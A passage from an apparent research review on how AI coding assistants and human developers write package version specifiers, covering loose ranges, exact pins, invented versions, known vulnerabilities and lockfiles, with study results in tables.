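Sharma and colleagues come closer to showing what newer agents write. They gave 60 tasks, ten in each of six package ecosystems, to Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every prompt described a feature and left the agent to decide whether it needed a package and which version to use. Each agent attempted each task three times under normal conditions, and the researchers kept the resulting manifests.

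However, they measured staleness, which is almost the opposite of looseness. They called a dependency stale if its specifier excluded the package's latest release. By that measure `pandas>=2` is never stale, while an exact pin becomes stale as soon as the maintainers publish a newer release. Opus wrote a stale specifier in 29% of the runs that declared the expected package, and DeepSeek in 39%. Neither model wrote one in any npm or Python run.

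The agents avoided stale versions in those two ecosystems mostly by running package-manager commands. In npm they used `npm install`, which records a caret range by default. In Python they used `uv add`, which normally records an open lower bound, and in a few cases they wrote one by hand. Most of these runs probably ended with a loose specifier, but Sharma and colleagues don't count each form of specifier. The samples are also small, with 17 npm runs and 44 Python runs for the two agents combined. In most of the npm runs, the agent never declared the package the researchers expected.

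The study does contain a clear count of one loose form, the major-version tag in GitHub Actions workflows. A workflow is a file that tells GitHub's servers how to build or test a project, and it can call reusable steps, or actions, published by other people. Both agents referred to these actions by major version alone, such as `actions/checkout@v4`, in all 60 runs (30 per agent). The tag `v4` moves to each new 4.x release, so it admits versions that nobody has published yet, but it excludes the current release, 7.0.1. Every run therefore produced specifiers that were both loose and out of date. The result is consistent but narrow, because the runs covered only ten popular actions.

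The same agents wrote specific version numbers for Maven, the main package manager for Java. DeepSeek, for example, chose version 5.11.4 of a testing library in all three runs of one task. Human-written Java projects also pin most of their dependencies, according to He and colleagues. So the same agent can look careful or careless depending on the ecosystem. A single rate of loose specifiers for each model would not show most of this variation.

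Loose specifiers also appear in the files that configure coding agents. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found that 260 of 1,063 setups (24.5%) with a configuration for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools, named a package without pinning its version. Typically, the setup used a command that downloads an npm package and runs it immediately, so the same line could run different code after the package is updated. These figures describe how people and their tools set up agents, not the manifests that agents write for other projects.

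None of these studies reports how often assistants write wildcards, "latest" tags or open lower bounds in a project's manifest, and none covers AI app builders, which generate an entire web application from a description. Xie's claim about those three forms therefore remains unmeasured, although a bare name in a Python requirements file has the same effect as a wildcard and is evidently common. Wang and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues have both published their data, so someone could fill part of this gap by sorting the existing specifiers by type, without rerunning any models.

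### What people write

Loose specifiers were normal long before coding assistants. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM*, Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues (2023) collected every package on npm up to October 2022 and sorted the version specifiers by type. For each year, they used only the newest release of each package so that packages with hundreds of releases would not dominate the results.

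In 2022, about 87% of dependencies had a specifier that could accept new releases, and about 13% had an exact pin. Exact pins and carets together made up about 95%, so carets alone made up roughly 82%. The remaining 5% included tildes, open lower bounds and wildcards.

When npm began in 2010, about 78% of dependencies had a minimum version but no maximum. Developers stopped using this form within three or four years, probably because it let breaking changes into their projects automatically.

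Xie's claim can be compared with this baseline. If "loose" includes carets, a rate of 80% or more for assistants would only match what people were already publishing. If it means wildcards, "latest" tags and open ranges, anything much above 5% of npm entries would be unusual. But the baseline comes from published packages, many of them libraries, for which ranges are recommended.

He and colleagues used a sample closer to ordinary applications, made up of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm but are not npm packages themselves. Semantic versioning ranges were still the most common choice, followed by exact pins, but pins had been becoming more common since about 2020. He and colleagues link the change to growing concern about malicious updates. Developers don't all see pinning as an improvement, and *Dependency Smells in JavaScript Projects* (2020) classes both pinned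 dependencies and overly permissive ranges as faults.

The human baseline is weaker for Python. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) studied the software bills of materials (inventories of a project's packages) that GitHub generates. In Python projects, an average of 80% of the listed packages had a version. The study traced 9,575 entries without a version. For 62% of them, the project's `requirements.txt` gave only the package's name. The rest had other causes, such as GitHub detecting the package from an import statement.

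That average of 20% without a version is close to the 17.5% that Twist and Zhang found in agents' new Python entries, and far below the rates in the PinTrace requirements files. The similarity is only suggestive, because GitHub's inventories can include packages that no manifest lists, and they don't record whether a person or an assistant wrote each line.

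## Why loose version specifiers persist

Studies of version specifiers have mostly counted them, without testing why so many are loose. Six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once. Each leads to a prediction that can be partly checked against existing data.

### File formats that allow omission

Assistants may leave out versions because the file format allows it. A line in `requirements.txt` can be just a package name. If this is the cause, models would include versions more often when the format has an obvious place for them, and always when the format requires them.

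Wang and colleagues favor this explanation, which they call "format affordance", and they compared two prompts on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 6% of references in requirements files and 95% in import comments. But the prompts differed in more than the format. The prompt for import comments included a pattern to copy, `import lib # version==x.y.z`, in which a missing version would leave a visible gap. The study doesn't describe an equivalent pattern for requirements files, so the pattern in the comment prompt could account for part of the difference.

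The format also can't explain why omission, which it permits, is more common in some models than in others. All ten wrote the same kind of file for the same tasks, yet their rates ranged from 6% to 59%.

Every new Go dependency that Twist and Zhang found had a version, as the explanation predicts. But Go's manifest, `go.mod`, requires one, so this is weak evidence about the agents. Even if an agent supplied a particular commit (a saved state of the package's code) instead of a version, the `go` command would convert it into a fixed version, according to Go's module reference.

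Requiring a version doesn't by itself prevent loose specifiers. `package.json` also requires a value for every dependency, but it accepts an asterisk. Go is stricter because of how it selects versions. Each version in `go.mod` is a minimum, and Go installs the highest minimum that any package in the project requires. Ardan Labs (2019), a Go training company, explains that Go doesn't move to a newer release that no manifest requires. Suppose a project requires version 1.2 of a package, one of its dependencies requires 1.4, and the newest release is 1.9. Go installs 1.4, while npm would normally install 1.9 if both requirements used carets.

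### Bare names in training data

Models may have picked up the habit of omitting versions from tutorials, which often tell readers to run commands such as `pip install requests`. This is an inference, because none of the studies of version specifiers compares what models write with their training data. The main indirect evidence is that many human-written requirements files also list packages without versions.

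PinTrace suggests that training examples set a default that a prompt can easily override. Import lines with version comments are presumably rare in ordinary Python code, but five of the ten models added a version to at least 88% of imports when the prompt gave them the pattern.

The other result comes from two Alibaba models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B, which were released on the same day and have the same reported training cutoff. Qwen3-235B gave versions for 62% of references in comments, while Qwen3-30B did so for 27%. If they learned from similar text, the frequency of names without versions in that text can't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues attribute differences within the Qwen family mainly to changes between model generations, but these two models are from the same generation.

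A more direct test would check whether assistants specify versions more often for libraries whose own documentation does so. The published PinTrace data would allow this test.

### Rewards for code that runs today

Xie argues that developers train code generators to produce code that compiles and passes tests, and that neither check reveals careless packaging. Such training favors a package name without a version, because it usually resolves to something that installs. If a command names no version and the latest release doesn't support the installed version of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser), npm installs the newest release that does. npm doesn't substitute another release for an exact version, so the installation fails if that version doesn't exist.

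The advantage can be large. Wang and colleagues ran each model's code on 724 BigCodeBench tasks, installing the versions the model named and the latest release where it named none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 49% of the tasks when it wrote a requirements file and 7% when it wrote version comments. Eight other models did better with requirements files, and only GPT-5.4 did about equally well in both formats. For the nine models that did worse with comments, most runs with comments stopped before any test could start, typically because installation failed.

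The requirements files for the 1,000 PinTrace tasks show a similar pattern across models. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek V3.2 gave versions most often and had the most installation failures, at 327 and 309 tasks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely gave versions and had 129 and 118 failures. This comparison is weaker than the one between formats because the models differ in many other ways.

Training that rewarded passing tests would therefore favor leaving versions out. It is unknown whether such training shaped these models. The three commercial models had low rates of giving versions, which would make sense if they had received the most training of this kind, but Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, also had a low rate.

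Such a reward would also miss the main risk of a loose specifier. A test that runs on the day the model writes the code can't detect a release that breaks the program six months later.

### Outdated knowledge of versions

Models tend to recall old version numbers, so leaving the number out avoids naming a bad one. If this is why models omit versions, the versions they omit should be the ones they are least likely to get right.

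The import comments don't support this. The ten models made up about 2,750 version numbers instead of leaving them out. However, the prompt required a version for every import, so it was a poor test of what they would do without that instruction.

Requirements files gave them that choice, and one result there does fit. Gemini 3.1 Pro put about 228 versions in its requirements files, and all of them existed, compared with about 86% of those in its comments. It may have given versions only for packages it had learned about in detail. But requirements files also allow ranges such as `>=2.0`, which are easier to get right than exact numbers. The published figures don't allow the same comparison for the other models, because Wang and colleagues filled in latest releases themselves and included them in the validity rates for requirements files.

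### Package-manager defaults

In many projects the assistant supplies only the package name, and the package manager writes the version specifier. According to npm's configuration page, `npm install` by default adds a caret to the version it saves, and the option to save exact versions is off.

The Python package manager uv writes a loose specifier by default. In an example from *Managing dependencies*, part of the documentation from uv's developer, Astral, the command `uv add httpx` saves `httpx>=0.27.2`, which has no upper limit. Astral's *Settings* lists three stricter alternatives, including exact pins, and describes the option for choosing among them as a preview that may change. pip, Python's standard installer, doesn't edit the manifest.

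| Command | Entry in the manifest | Accepts the next major version? |
|---|---|---|
| `npm install fastify` | `"fastify": "^5.6.0"` | No |
| `uv add httpx` | `httpx>=0.27.2` | Yes |
| `uv add httpx --frozen` | `httpx` | Yes |
| `pip install httpx` | None | Depends on what the developer or assistant writes |

If defaults are the cause, different models should produce the same kind of specifier when they use the same package manager. This fits the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, in which two agents running different models got similar results in npm and Python, where both relied mostly on package-manager commands. A stronger test would be to rerun the same agents with npm's option to save exact versions turned on. If they then produced exact pins, the looseness would have come from npm's settings.

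With plain pip, the assistant has to write the line in `requirements.txt` itself, so the version specifier depends more on its habits. This may be one reason bare package names are common in generated requirements files.

Project templates can have the same effect as package-manager defaults. A template's author chooses its specifiers, and an assistant that starts from the template may never change them. An AI app builder that used one template for every project would copy the same specifiers into thousands of applications. Twist and Zhang report that a few pull requests that set up entire projects account for much of the variety in new dependencies. Their counts don't show whether the agent, a package manager or a template wrote each line.

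### What users ask for

People usually ask an assistant for a feature, such as a page that lists saved notes, and seldom for an installation they can repeat exactly a year later.

*The role of library versions in Developer-ChatGPT conversations* (Raj and Costa, 2024) examined 486 conversations from 2023 whose code used outside libraries. Twist and Zhang compare their own figure with the 9% from this study. ChatGPT suggested installing a package in 131 of the conversations, but only 24 of those mentioned a version. Across all 486, 47 mentioned a version, and in 39 of those the user had brought it up. Some users pasted in their manifest to give ChatGPT context. In ten conversations, users were trying to fix an incompatibility, which ChatGPT's own answers had caused in nine cases.

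These numbers are probably a little low, because the search recognized only version numbers in the usual three-part form. They are also for a chatbot that is now more than three years old. Still, they suggest that users tend to mention versions when the code has to fit an existing project or when something has gone wrong.

Prompts apparently asked for versions in both import comments and requirements files, but this worked much less well for requirements files. Models therefore probably don't omit versions only because nobody asks for them. They may respond better when the request also shows where to put the version number.

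Xie proposes a broader explanation, that AI generators "optimize for presence", meaning they add the build step or package that the user asks for but rarely check for things that shouldn't be there. This fits the Claude Code leak, which happened because no rule kept the debugging file out of the package.

The explanation fits version ranges less well. A bare name in a requirements file lacks a version that should be there, rather than including something that should have been left out, though one could say that the user never asks to exclude the package's future releases. Xie doesn't measure any of this. Researchers could test it by giving agents the same tasks with and without a request for repeatable installation, then comparing the specifiers.

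### How much of this is specific to AI

Most of these causes affect people too. Programmers use the same file formats and package managers, usually work from feature requests, and test their code on the day they write it. Most npm dependencies already had carets in 2022. He et al. also found that most projects used either only ranges or only exact pins, which suggests that developers seldom consider the choice separately for each package.

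Wang and colleagues write that a person consults changelogs and security advisories before choosing a version, whereas an AI model chooses one without anyone noticing. Some developers do work that carefully, but the number of default caret ranges on npm suggests that many accept whatever range the package manager writes.

Two causes of loose specifiers are specific to models, which learn bare package names from training data and have outdated knowledge of versions. A person who adds a package usually installs it first and can copy the version number from their computer. A chat model that only writes text has installed nothing, so it must either write a version from memory or leave it out. This may be why versions were missing much more often in the PinTrace requirements files than in human-written Python projects, although the PinTrace tasks were also much smaller than typical projects.

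### Why agents in existing projects may do better

An agent working in an existing project can get version information that a chat model lacks. It can read the manifest and copy the style of the other entries. It can install the package and check which version it got, or let the package manager write the entry. If a version doesn't exist, the installation fails and the agent can try another.

Two results support Twist and Zhang's view that version information helps models. In Raj and Costa's conversations, ChatGPT kept using a version in later answers once a user had mentioned it. When Wang and colleagues put suitable versions in the prompt, far more of the generated code installed and passed its tests.

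Nobody has tested which of these advantages matters most. Twist and Zhang studied only projects with more than 100 stars, whose manifests may be tidier than average. Their count included every pull request, and maintainers had merged only 57% of those that added dependencies, so human review isn't a simple explanation for the result. Wang and colleagues make no claims about agents.

An agent that follows a project's style can also copy its faults. If every line in `requirements.txt` is a bare name, the agent will add another. In a new project, the agent has no entries to copy but can still run the package manager, so the package manager's default is likely to matter more.

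### The case for ranges

A version range lets a project receive security fixes without anyone having to edit the manifest, as they would with an exact pin.

Ranges also let packages share dependencies. If one library needs `^1.2.0` of a package and another needs `^1.4.0`, a single copy of version 1.5.0 satisfies both. If the libraries pin 1.2.0 and 1.4.0 instead, npm has to install both versions. The installation would fail in most other package managers, because they allow only one version of each package.

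Upper limits can cause the same problem. If one library accepts only versions of a dependency below 2.0 and another needs at least 2.1, no version satisfies both, even if the first library would work with 2.1. A uv developer gives this as the reason uv sets only a lower bound by default.

To measure these effects, He and colleagues simulated a year of installations for the 20,000 npm packages and GitHub projects in their sample, using an npm option that ignores releases after a chosen date. For five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, they determined what npm would have installed from each project's original manifest. They then repeated the calculation with the carets and tildes removed, which pinned those direct dependencies to exact versions.

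| Average per project | Original manifest | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in more than one version | 22.38 | 23.51 |
| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependency specifiers that accept new releases | 432.35 | 427.83 |

Pinning raised the average number of vulnerable dependencies by about 27% and outdated ones by 47%. The number of specifiers that could let in a malicious release fell by only 1%, because most belonged to transitive dependencies. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, not counting those used only during development.

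In the largest projects, pinning made this exposure worse. In the statistical model by He et al., the turning point is 498 dependencies, a size that 26% of the GitHub projects reached. Pins can force npm to install extra versions of a package, and each version may bring in more dependencies with their own version ranges.

The simulation probably makes pinning look worse than it is. It left every pin unchanged for a year, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It also pinned each package to the lowest version in its range. A project with `^1.2.0` might already have been running 1.8.0, but the simulation moved it back to 1.2.0. A developer who pinned the version in use would start with fewer outdated packages and probably fewer known flaws.

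Practitioners disagree about the tradeoffs of pinning dependencies. He et al. cite a 2020 survey in which npm developers generally saw pins as a sign of future maintenance trouble, and a 2023 survey in which 17 experts and 134 developers ranked pinning among the three most cost-effective safeguards against supply-chain attacks. The 2020 survey didn't ask about such attacks, which may explain much of the difference.

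A loose specifier can be a reasonable choice, particularly in a library or in an application with a committed lockfile. A bare name such as `httpx` is harder to justify, because `httpx>=0.27.2` allows the same future fixes and also stops the resolver from choosing a release older than the one the developer started with.

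## Why an exact version is not always a safer one

An exact pin keeps whichever version somebody chose, so its safety depends on that choice and on later updates. An assistant that writes version numbers from memory often chooses badly, and developers may never update the pin. Security guides often advise developers to pin every dependency to an exact version. GitHub's *Best practices for maintaining dependencies* recommends regular scans and automatic security patches as well as pinning and lockfiles.

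### A missed fix and a malicious release

A Python project with the line `requests==2.31.0` pins Requests, a popular library for making web requests, to a version from May 2023. Version 2.32.0, released in May 2024, fixed a security flaw in which turning off certificate checks for one request could leave them off for later requests to the same server. The pinned project keeps this flaw until somebody edits the line, whereas a project with `requests>=2.31.0` would have received the fix the next time somebody installed it from scratch.

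By contrast, an exact pin was safer for color, an npm package that converts between color formats. On September 8, 2025, attackers published a malicious version, 5.0.1, that stole cryptocurrency from wallets in the user's browser, according to Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded*. The range `^5.0.0` accepted this release, but an exact pin on 5.0.0 excluded it.

The two dangers also differ in how long they last and how directly they cause harm. The flaw in `requests` stays in the pinned project for years, but an attacker still has to find a way to use it. Many published vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, as He and colleagues note. The range on `color` was dangerous only to people who installed the package before npm removed the bad release, but it put the attacker's code in their projects immediately.

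### Versions from memory

Wang and colleagues found that the versions models wrote in import comments were usually old. For Kimi K2.5, the median version came out 9 months before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. For Qwen3.5-397B, the gap was 31 months, and the other eight models fell in between.

Those two extremes are uncertain because the researchers got the cutoffs of six models, including these two, by asking the models. Six models also wrote version 2.2.5 of NumPy, which came out in April 2025, after their supposed cutoffs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models predicted the next number in the series. That is probably right for Llama 4 Scout, which came out the same month, but some of the others came out much later and may have been trained on more recent data than their supposed cutoffs suggest.

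The release dates don't depend on the cutoffs. The median version dated from March 2023 for Qwen3-235B, June 2023 for Qwen3.5-397B and about April 2024 for GPT-5.4. By February 2026, the date of the study's package data, these versions were about two to three years old. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn a version released years before the cutoff better than a recent one because it appears in far more tutorials and manifests.

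The models also tended to choose the same versions. When they gave a version for the requests library, it was 2.31.0 in 75% of cases. For Django REST framework, a toolkit for building web services, it was 3.14.0 in 73% of cases. If one of these versions has a flaw, the same flaw enters many unrelated projects. However, a version from 2023 is unlikely to be a malicious release.

Some of the versions never existed. Models wrote about 20,000 version numbers in import comments, and 2,757 of them (14%) looked plausible but matched no release. Another 241 failed because the package name was wrong. The study reports a lower overall rate of 11% because its total includes references without a version. Its figures for individual models conflict. The text gives Qwen3-30B the lowest share of invalid versions, 7.3%, while the results table implies that it had the highest, 20.6%.

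One common error was `opencv-python==4.8.0`. This image-processing library uses four-part version numbers, such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76, so the exact pin matches no release. The specifier `opencv-python>=4.8.0` would have worked. An invented version number usually makes the installation fail. It is less dangerous than an invented package name, because outsiders can't normally publish releases of somebody else's package.

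### Why remembered versions fail to install

Installation failed in 124 of the 1,000 PinTrace tasks when GPT-5.4 wrote import comments, and in 472 when Qwen3-235B did. The most common cause was a conflict, in which two pinned packages needed incompatible versions of a third. Such conflicts stopped between 84 and 249 tasks, depending on the model. Another 8 to 134 failed because an old package needed `distutils`, a module that Python removed in version 3.12.

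Wang and colleagues then ran the BigCodeBench tasks on four versions of Python. The table shows the share of tasks that passed for two of the models.

| Python version | GPT-5.4, comments | Claude Sonnet 4.6, comments | GPT-5.4, requirements file | Claude Sonnet 4.6, requirements file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 4.9% | 42.4% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 3.10 | 46.9% | 30.1% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| 3.12 | 49.7% | 9.6% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
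| 3.14 | 12.6% | 9.1% | 49.1% | 49.2% |

The exact versions Claude specified worked best on Python 3.8, released in 2019. GPT-5.4 specified newer versions, which worked well on 3.10 and 3.12, but most of its programs failed on 3.14. Exact versions can therefore stop working when a developer upgrades Python, even if nobody has changed the project.

The poor results for requirements files on older versions of Python probably come from the study's method. Most references in these files had no version, and the researchers assigned them the latest release as of February 2026, which often no longer supported Python 3.8 or 3.10. This in effect turned each bare name into an exact pin. An installer given only the bare name would normally look for an older release that supports the user's Python version.

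### Testing the neighboring versions

A task could fail because the model chose a bad version or because its code was faulty. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues left the code unchanged and replaced only the versions that failed to install. For each one, they tried up to three earlier and three later releases, with at most 40 combinations per task. They used only tasks in which none of the model's versions had a known vulnerability, so that switching to a safer version couldn't affect the result.

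Across the ten models, 1,657 tasks qualified. A neighboring version fixed the installation in 746 of them (45%), and in 526 of those the code also passed an automatic check that it used the packages' functions correctly. Only five of the repairs introduced a new known vulnerability.

Installation happens before the program runs, so faulty program logic can't make it fail. The second result is therefore more informative. About 70% of the programs that became installable were also compatible with the packages they used, which suggests that the model had written reasonable code but specified a bad version number. The success rate ranged from 17% of GPT-5.4's tasks to 55% of Qwen3-30B's. The other 911 tasks remain unexplained, though a working version may have been more than three releases away, or several packages may have needed to change together.

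### Known vulnerabilities in the two formats

Wang and colleagues also counted the tasks in which at least one package had a known-vulnerable version.

| Model | Requirements file | Import comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.1% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.2% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 36.9% | 50.4% |
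| Qwen3-235B | 36.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 30.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.8% | 51.7% |

Every model had more vulnerable tasks in the format where it gave more versions, which was import comments for nine models and requirements files for Qwen3-30B. The reversal for Qwen3-30B suggests that the versions themselves, rather than something else about import comments, raise the rate of vulnerable tasks.

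These percentages don't describe ordinary projects, because PinTrace includes only libraries with at least one published vulnerability. The study also doesn't test whether the generated program uses the flawed part of a library.

### Versions the models never wrote

When a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the February 2026 release, and the percentages also include flaws in those releases. The abstract nevertheless describes the results as vulnerabilities in the versions that models specified.

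GPT-5.4 gave only about 176 versions in its requirements files, yet the researchers counted 427 vulnerable references there. At least 251 of those references (59%) must therefore be to versions that the researchers filled in.

The same thing happened in import comments. The most common vulnerable version there was Django 6.0.1, which all ten models specified, 400 times in total, according to the study. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025. GPT-5.4's training data end in August 2025, and the study found that it never wrote a version released after that date. It can't have chosen 6.0.1, so the researchers' substitutions must account for at least some of the 400. Flask 3.1.2, released in August 2025, probably reached the list of common vulnerable versions in the same way.

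Wang and colleagues cite both versions as evidence that all the models share a bias from their training data. Neither version supports that claim, but requests 2.31.0 still does.

The difference between the formats remains despite this problem, at least for GPT-5.4. The model left out the version for only about 115 references in import comments, so it wrote the version for at least 712 of its 827 vulnerable references there. In requirements files, it wrote the version for at most 176 vulnerable references. For most models, the table mainly compares versions learned in training with the latest releases as of February 2026, which were safer.

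Evaluating dependencies as of a fixed date is also somewhat unfair to package names listed without a version. If the latest release has a flaw, new installations that use the bare name get the repaired version as soon as the maintainers publish it, while an exact pin keeps installing the flawed one until someone changes it.

### Agents that look versions up

The PinTrace models couldn't search a package registry, but coding agents can. In the newer experiments by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 checked Maven Central, the main registry for Java, in 24 of 30 runs and wrote an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash checked it in 14 runs and wrote an outdated version in 19.

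Checking the registry didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run it found the newest release of a database connector, 26.7.0, and still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". But some old versions were sensible choices. Both agents pinned an older release of a Go package because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had.

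These results suggest that agents with registry access choose more recent versions than the PinTrace models did. Sharma and colleagues didn't check each version for vulnerabilities, so the results can't show how much safer those versions are.

### Agents and people in real projects

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* compares known vulnerabilities in the dependencies that agents and people choose. It covers 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub projects. The researchers checked each added or updated package for vulnerabilities that were public before the pull request was submitted.

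| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Changes that removed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect | –98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities about one and a half times as often as people did. For 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, a patched version was already available. However, both agents and people rarely chose vulnerable versions, and agents removed almost as many vulnerabilities as they added.

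The difference in net effect is much larger, but it may reflect the work more than who did it. The researchers didn't know whether agents and people had the same tasks. A developer assigned to clear security warnings will remove many vulnerabilities, while an agent building a new feature has little opportunity to remove any. Deleting a vulnerable package also counts as a fix, and people removed about 23,700 dependencies, compared with about 15,700 for agents. The people's changes came from only 6,618 pull requests, so a few large cleanups could account for much of their total.

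The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers handled ranges such as `^1.2.0` when they extracted version numbers from manifests. If they checked only 1.2.0, they may have counted a vulnerability that a new installation would avoid.

Fixing the vulnerable versions that agents chose also tended to require larger changes. About 37% of them needed an upgrade to a new major version, compared with 13% of those chosen by people. Such an upgrade may break existing code, so developers are more likely to postpone it.

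Wang and colleagues report a far worse result. Only 63 of the 1,289 vulnerable versions in their study had a safe alternative with the same major version. But they counted an alternative as safe only if it had no known vulnerabilities, whereas in the pull-request study the target was the first release that fixed a particular vulnerability. A small update can often fix one serious vulnerability even if a lesser one remains.

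### Why two vendors report much higher rates

More alarming figures come from two security companies that sell products to address the problem they describe. *State of Dependency Management 2025*, a report from Endor Labs (Plate and Compagna, 2025), found that 49% of the versions coding agents imported had known vulnerabilities and 34% didn't exist. Only about one in five was safe. Giving the agents tools made their choices three times safer. The report's public summary doesn't name the models or explain how the researchers chose the tasks.

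Sonatype asked GPT-5 to recommend upgrades for packages used in 856 business applications. About 28% of its 36,870 recommendations named versions that didn't exist. The model also rated its confidence in each recommendation. Only 1.7% of its high-confidence recommendations named nonexistent versions, compared with 47% of its low-confidence ones, but it expressed high confidence in fewer than 4% of cases.

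GPT-5 also recommended color 5.0.1, the malicious release from September 2025. A developer who followed that advice would have pinned the attacker's version. npm had removed the release, so the installation would normally have failed, but a company that kept its own copies of packages might still have had it.

These rates are much higher than the 2.46% in agents' pull requests mainly because the studies measured different things. GPT-5 had no access to current registry data, and Endor Labs found that agents did better with tools, which suggests that its main figures also come from agents without that access. An agent working on a real project usually tries to install the version it chose, and can correct one that doesn't exist before submitting the code. The pull requests also included every kind of package, many of which have never had a published vulnerability.

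Sonatype's results are less alarming when compared with the packages the businesses already had. GPT-5's recommendations made 345 components less secure, about 1% of the total, but overall security improved. Always choosing the latest version improved security more than twice as much. Sonatype estimates that this would take 314 hours of work per application, because new versions often break existing code. Sonatype sells an alternative, so it benefits if the estimate is high.

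### How a pin ages

Even a well-chosen version can become outdated. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) uses the term "stale pin" for an exact dependency version that a library keeps even though a newer, compatible one was available before the library's own release. The paper notes that vulnerability fixes usually arrive in small, compatible updates, so a library with a stale pin can miss one that would have been easy to install.

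*Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies* (Rahman, Marley and colleagues, 2025) followed dependencies over time in npm, PyPI and Cargo. Ranges that stay within one major version, such as npm's caret, were the least likely to become vulnerable. Ranges that also accept new major versions were the least likely to become outdated. Caret-style ranges were still the most common type among vulnerable dependencies, probably because developers use them so often, so the count of vulnerable dependencies is a poor measure of the risk of each one. The study is observational, and projects that pin may differ from others in ways that also affect their security.

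Regular updates can keep pinned versions current, but they take work. *Dependency pinning*, from the makers of the automatic update tool Renovate, warns that developers may wake to ten new pull requests a day. If developers approve these without reviewing them, pinning offers little protection, because a pull request can introduce a malicious release.

### What pinning direct dependencies leaves open

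Pins also protect only the packages they name, so a malicious release of a transitive dependency can still be installed. "Pinning Is Futile," by Hao He and colleagues, argues that this makes pinning direct dependencies ineffective as a defense against malicious releases in npm.

In their statistical model, the effect depends on the size of the project. Pinning changes the natural logarithm of the number of specifiers that accept new releases by approximately −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*N*), where *N* is the number of packages installed. The formula gives these estimates:

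| Packages installed | Effect of pinning direct dependencies |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 23% fewer specifiers that accept new releases |
| 150 | About 9% fewer |
| 498 | No change |
| 1,000 | About 6% more |

"Futile" is therefore too strong a word for pinning direct dependencies in a small project, where they make up a large share of the total. But even there, most of the specifiers that accept new releases remain after pinning, and a malicious release can get in through any one of them.

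In large projects, the increase comes from duplicate packages. Suppose a project uses packages B and D, both with caret ranges, and B also uses D. npm can install one copy of D, version 1.5.0, for both the project and B. If that copy has two dependencies of its own, the installation contains five specifiers that accept new releases: two in the project, one in B and two in D.

Now suppose the developer pins B to its current version and D to 1.2.0, but B needs D 1.4.0 or later. npm then has to install both D 1.2.0 and D 1.5.0. The project's own two specifiers no longer accept new releases, but B's range for D and the two ranges in D 1.5.0 still do. If D 1.2.0 has three dependencies with ranges, the total rises from five to six. If the developer had pinned D to 1.5.0 instead, npm would still have needed only one copy, and the total would have fallen to three.

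He and colleagues also simulated a shared defense, in which the maintainers of 100 carefully chosen packages pin their dependencies and review every update. This reduced the average reach of an attack on one of npm's 1,000 most influential packages by about 30%. The simulated maintainers recognize every malicious release immediately, so the real benefit would be smaller. For a single application, He and colleagues recommend committing a lockfile, which also fixes the versions of transitive dependencies.

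The simulation of individual projects pinned each package to the lowest version its range allowed. This is closer to what an assistant does when it writes versions from memory than to what a developer does when pinning the version in use. A remembered version from 2023 is more likely to have known vulnerabilities and to make npm install a second copy of a package the project already has.

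## Why lockfiles go missing and what their absence changes

Pinning a project's direct dependencies doesn't pin the packages they depend on. A lockfile pins those too, but only if somebody generates it, commits it and installs from it. Without one, the package manager chooses versions again for each new installation, so two people who install the same project a month apart can get different code.

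### What a lockfile records

In the small case from npm's documentation, project A depends on B and C, which need different versions of a third package, D. With some version numbers filled in, A's manifest might contain these lines:

```json
"dependencies": {
  "b": "^1.2.0",
  "c": "^3.0.0"
}
```

Running `npm install` would then produce a lockfile along these lines, shortened to the main fields:

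```json
"packages": {
  "": {
    "dependencies": { "b": "^1.2.0", "c": "^3.0.0" }
  },
  "node_modules/b": {
    "version": "1.4.1",
    "resolved": "(download address)",
    "integrity": "sha512-...",
    "dependencies": { "d": "^1.0.0" }
  },
  "node_modules/c": {
    "version": "3.0.2",
    "resolved": "(download address)",
    "integrity": "sha512-...",
    "dependencies": { "d": "^2.0.0" }
  },
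  "node_modules/d": {
    "version": "1.8.0",
    "resolved": "(download address)",
    "integrity": "sha512-..."
  },
  "node_modules/c/node_modules/d": {
    "version": "2.3.1",
    "resolved": "(download address)",
    "integrity": "sha512-..."
  }
}
```

The lockfile has four package entries for the manifest's two lines. The first block repeats the manifest's ranges, and each later entry's label shows where npm put that package. B would accept any 1.x release of D, but npm installs 1.8.0 as long as this lockfile stays in place. According to npm, an entry also carries a flag if the package has an install hook.

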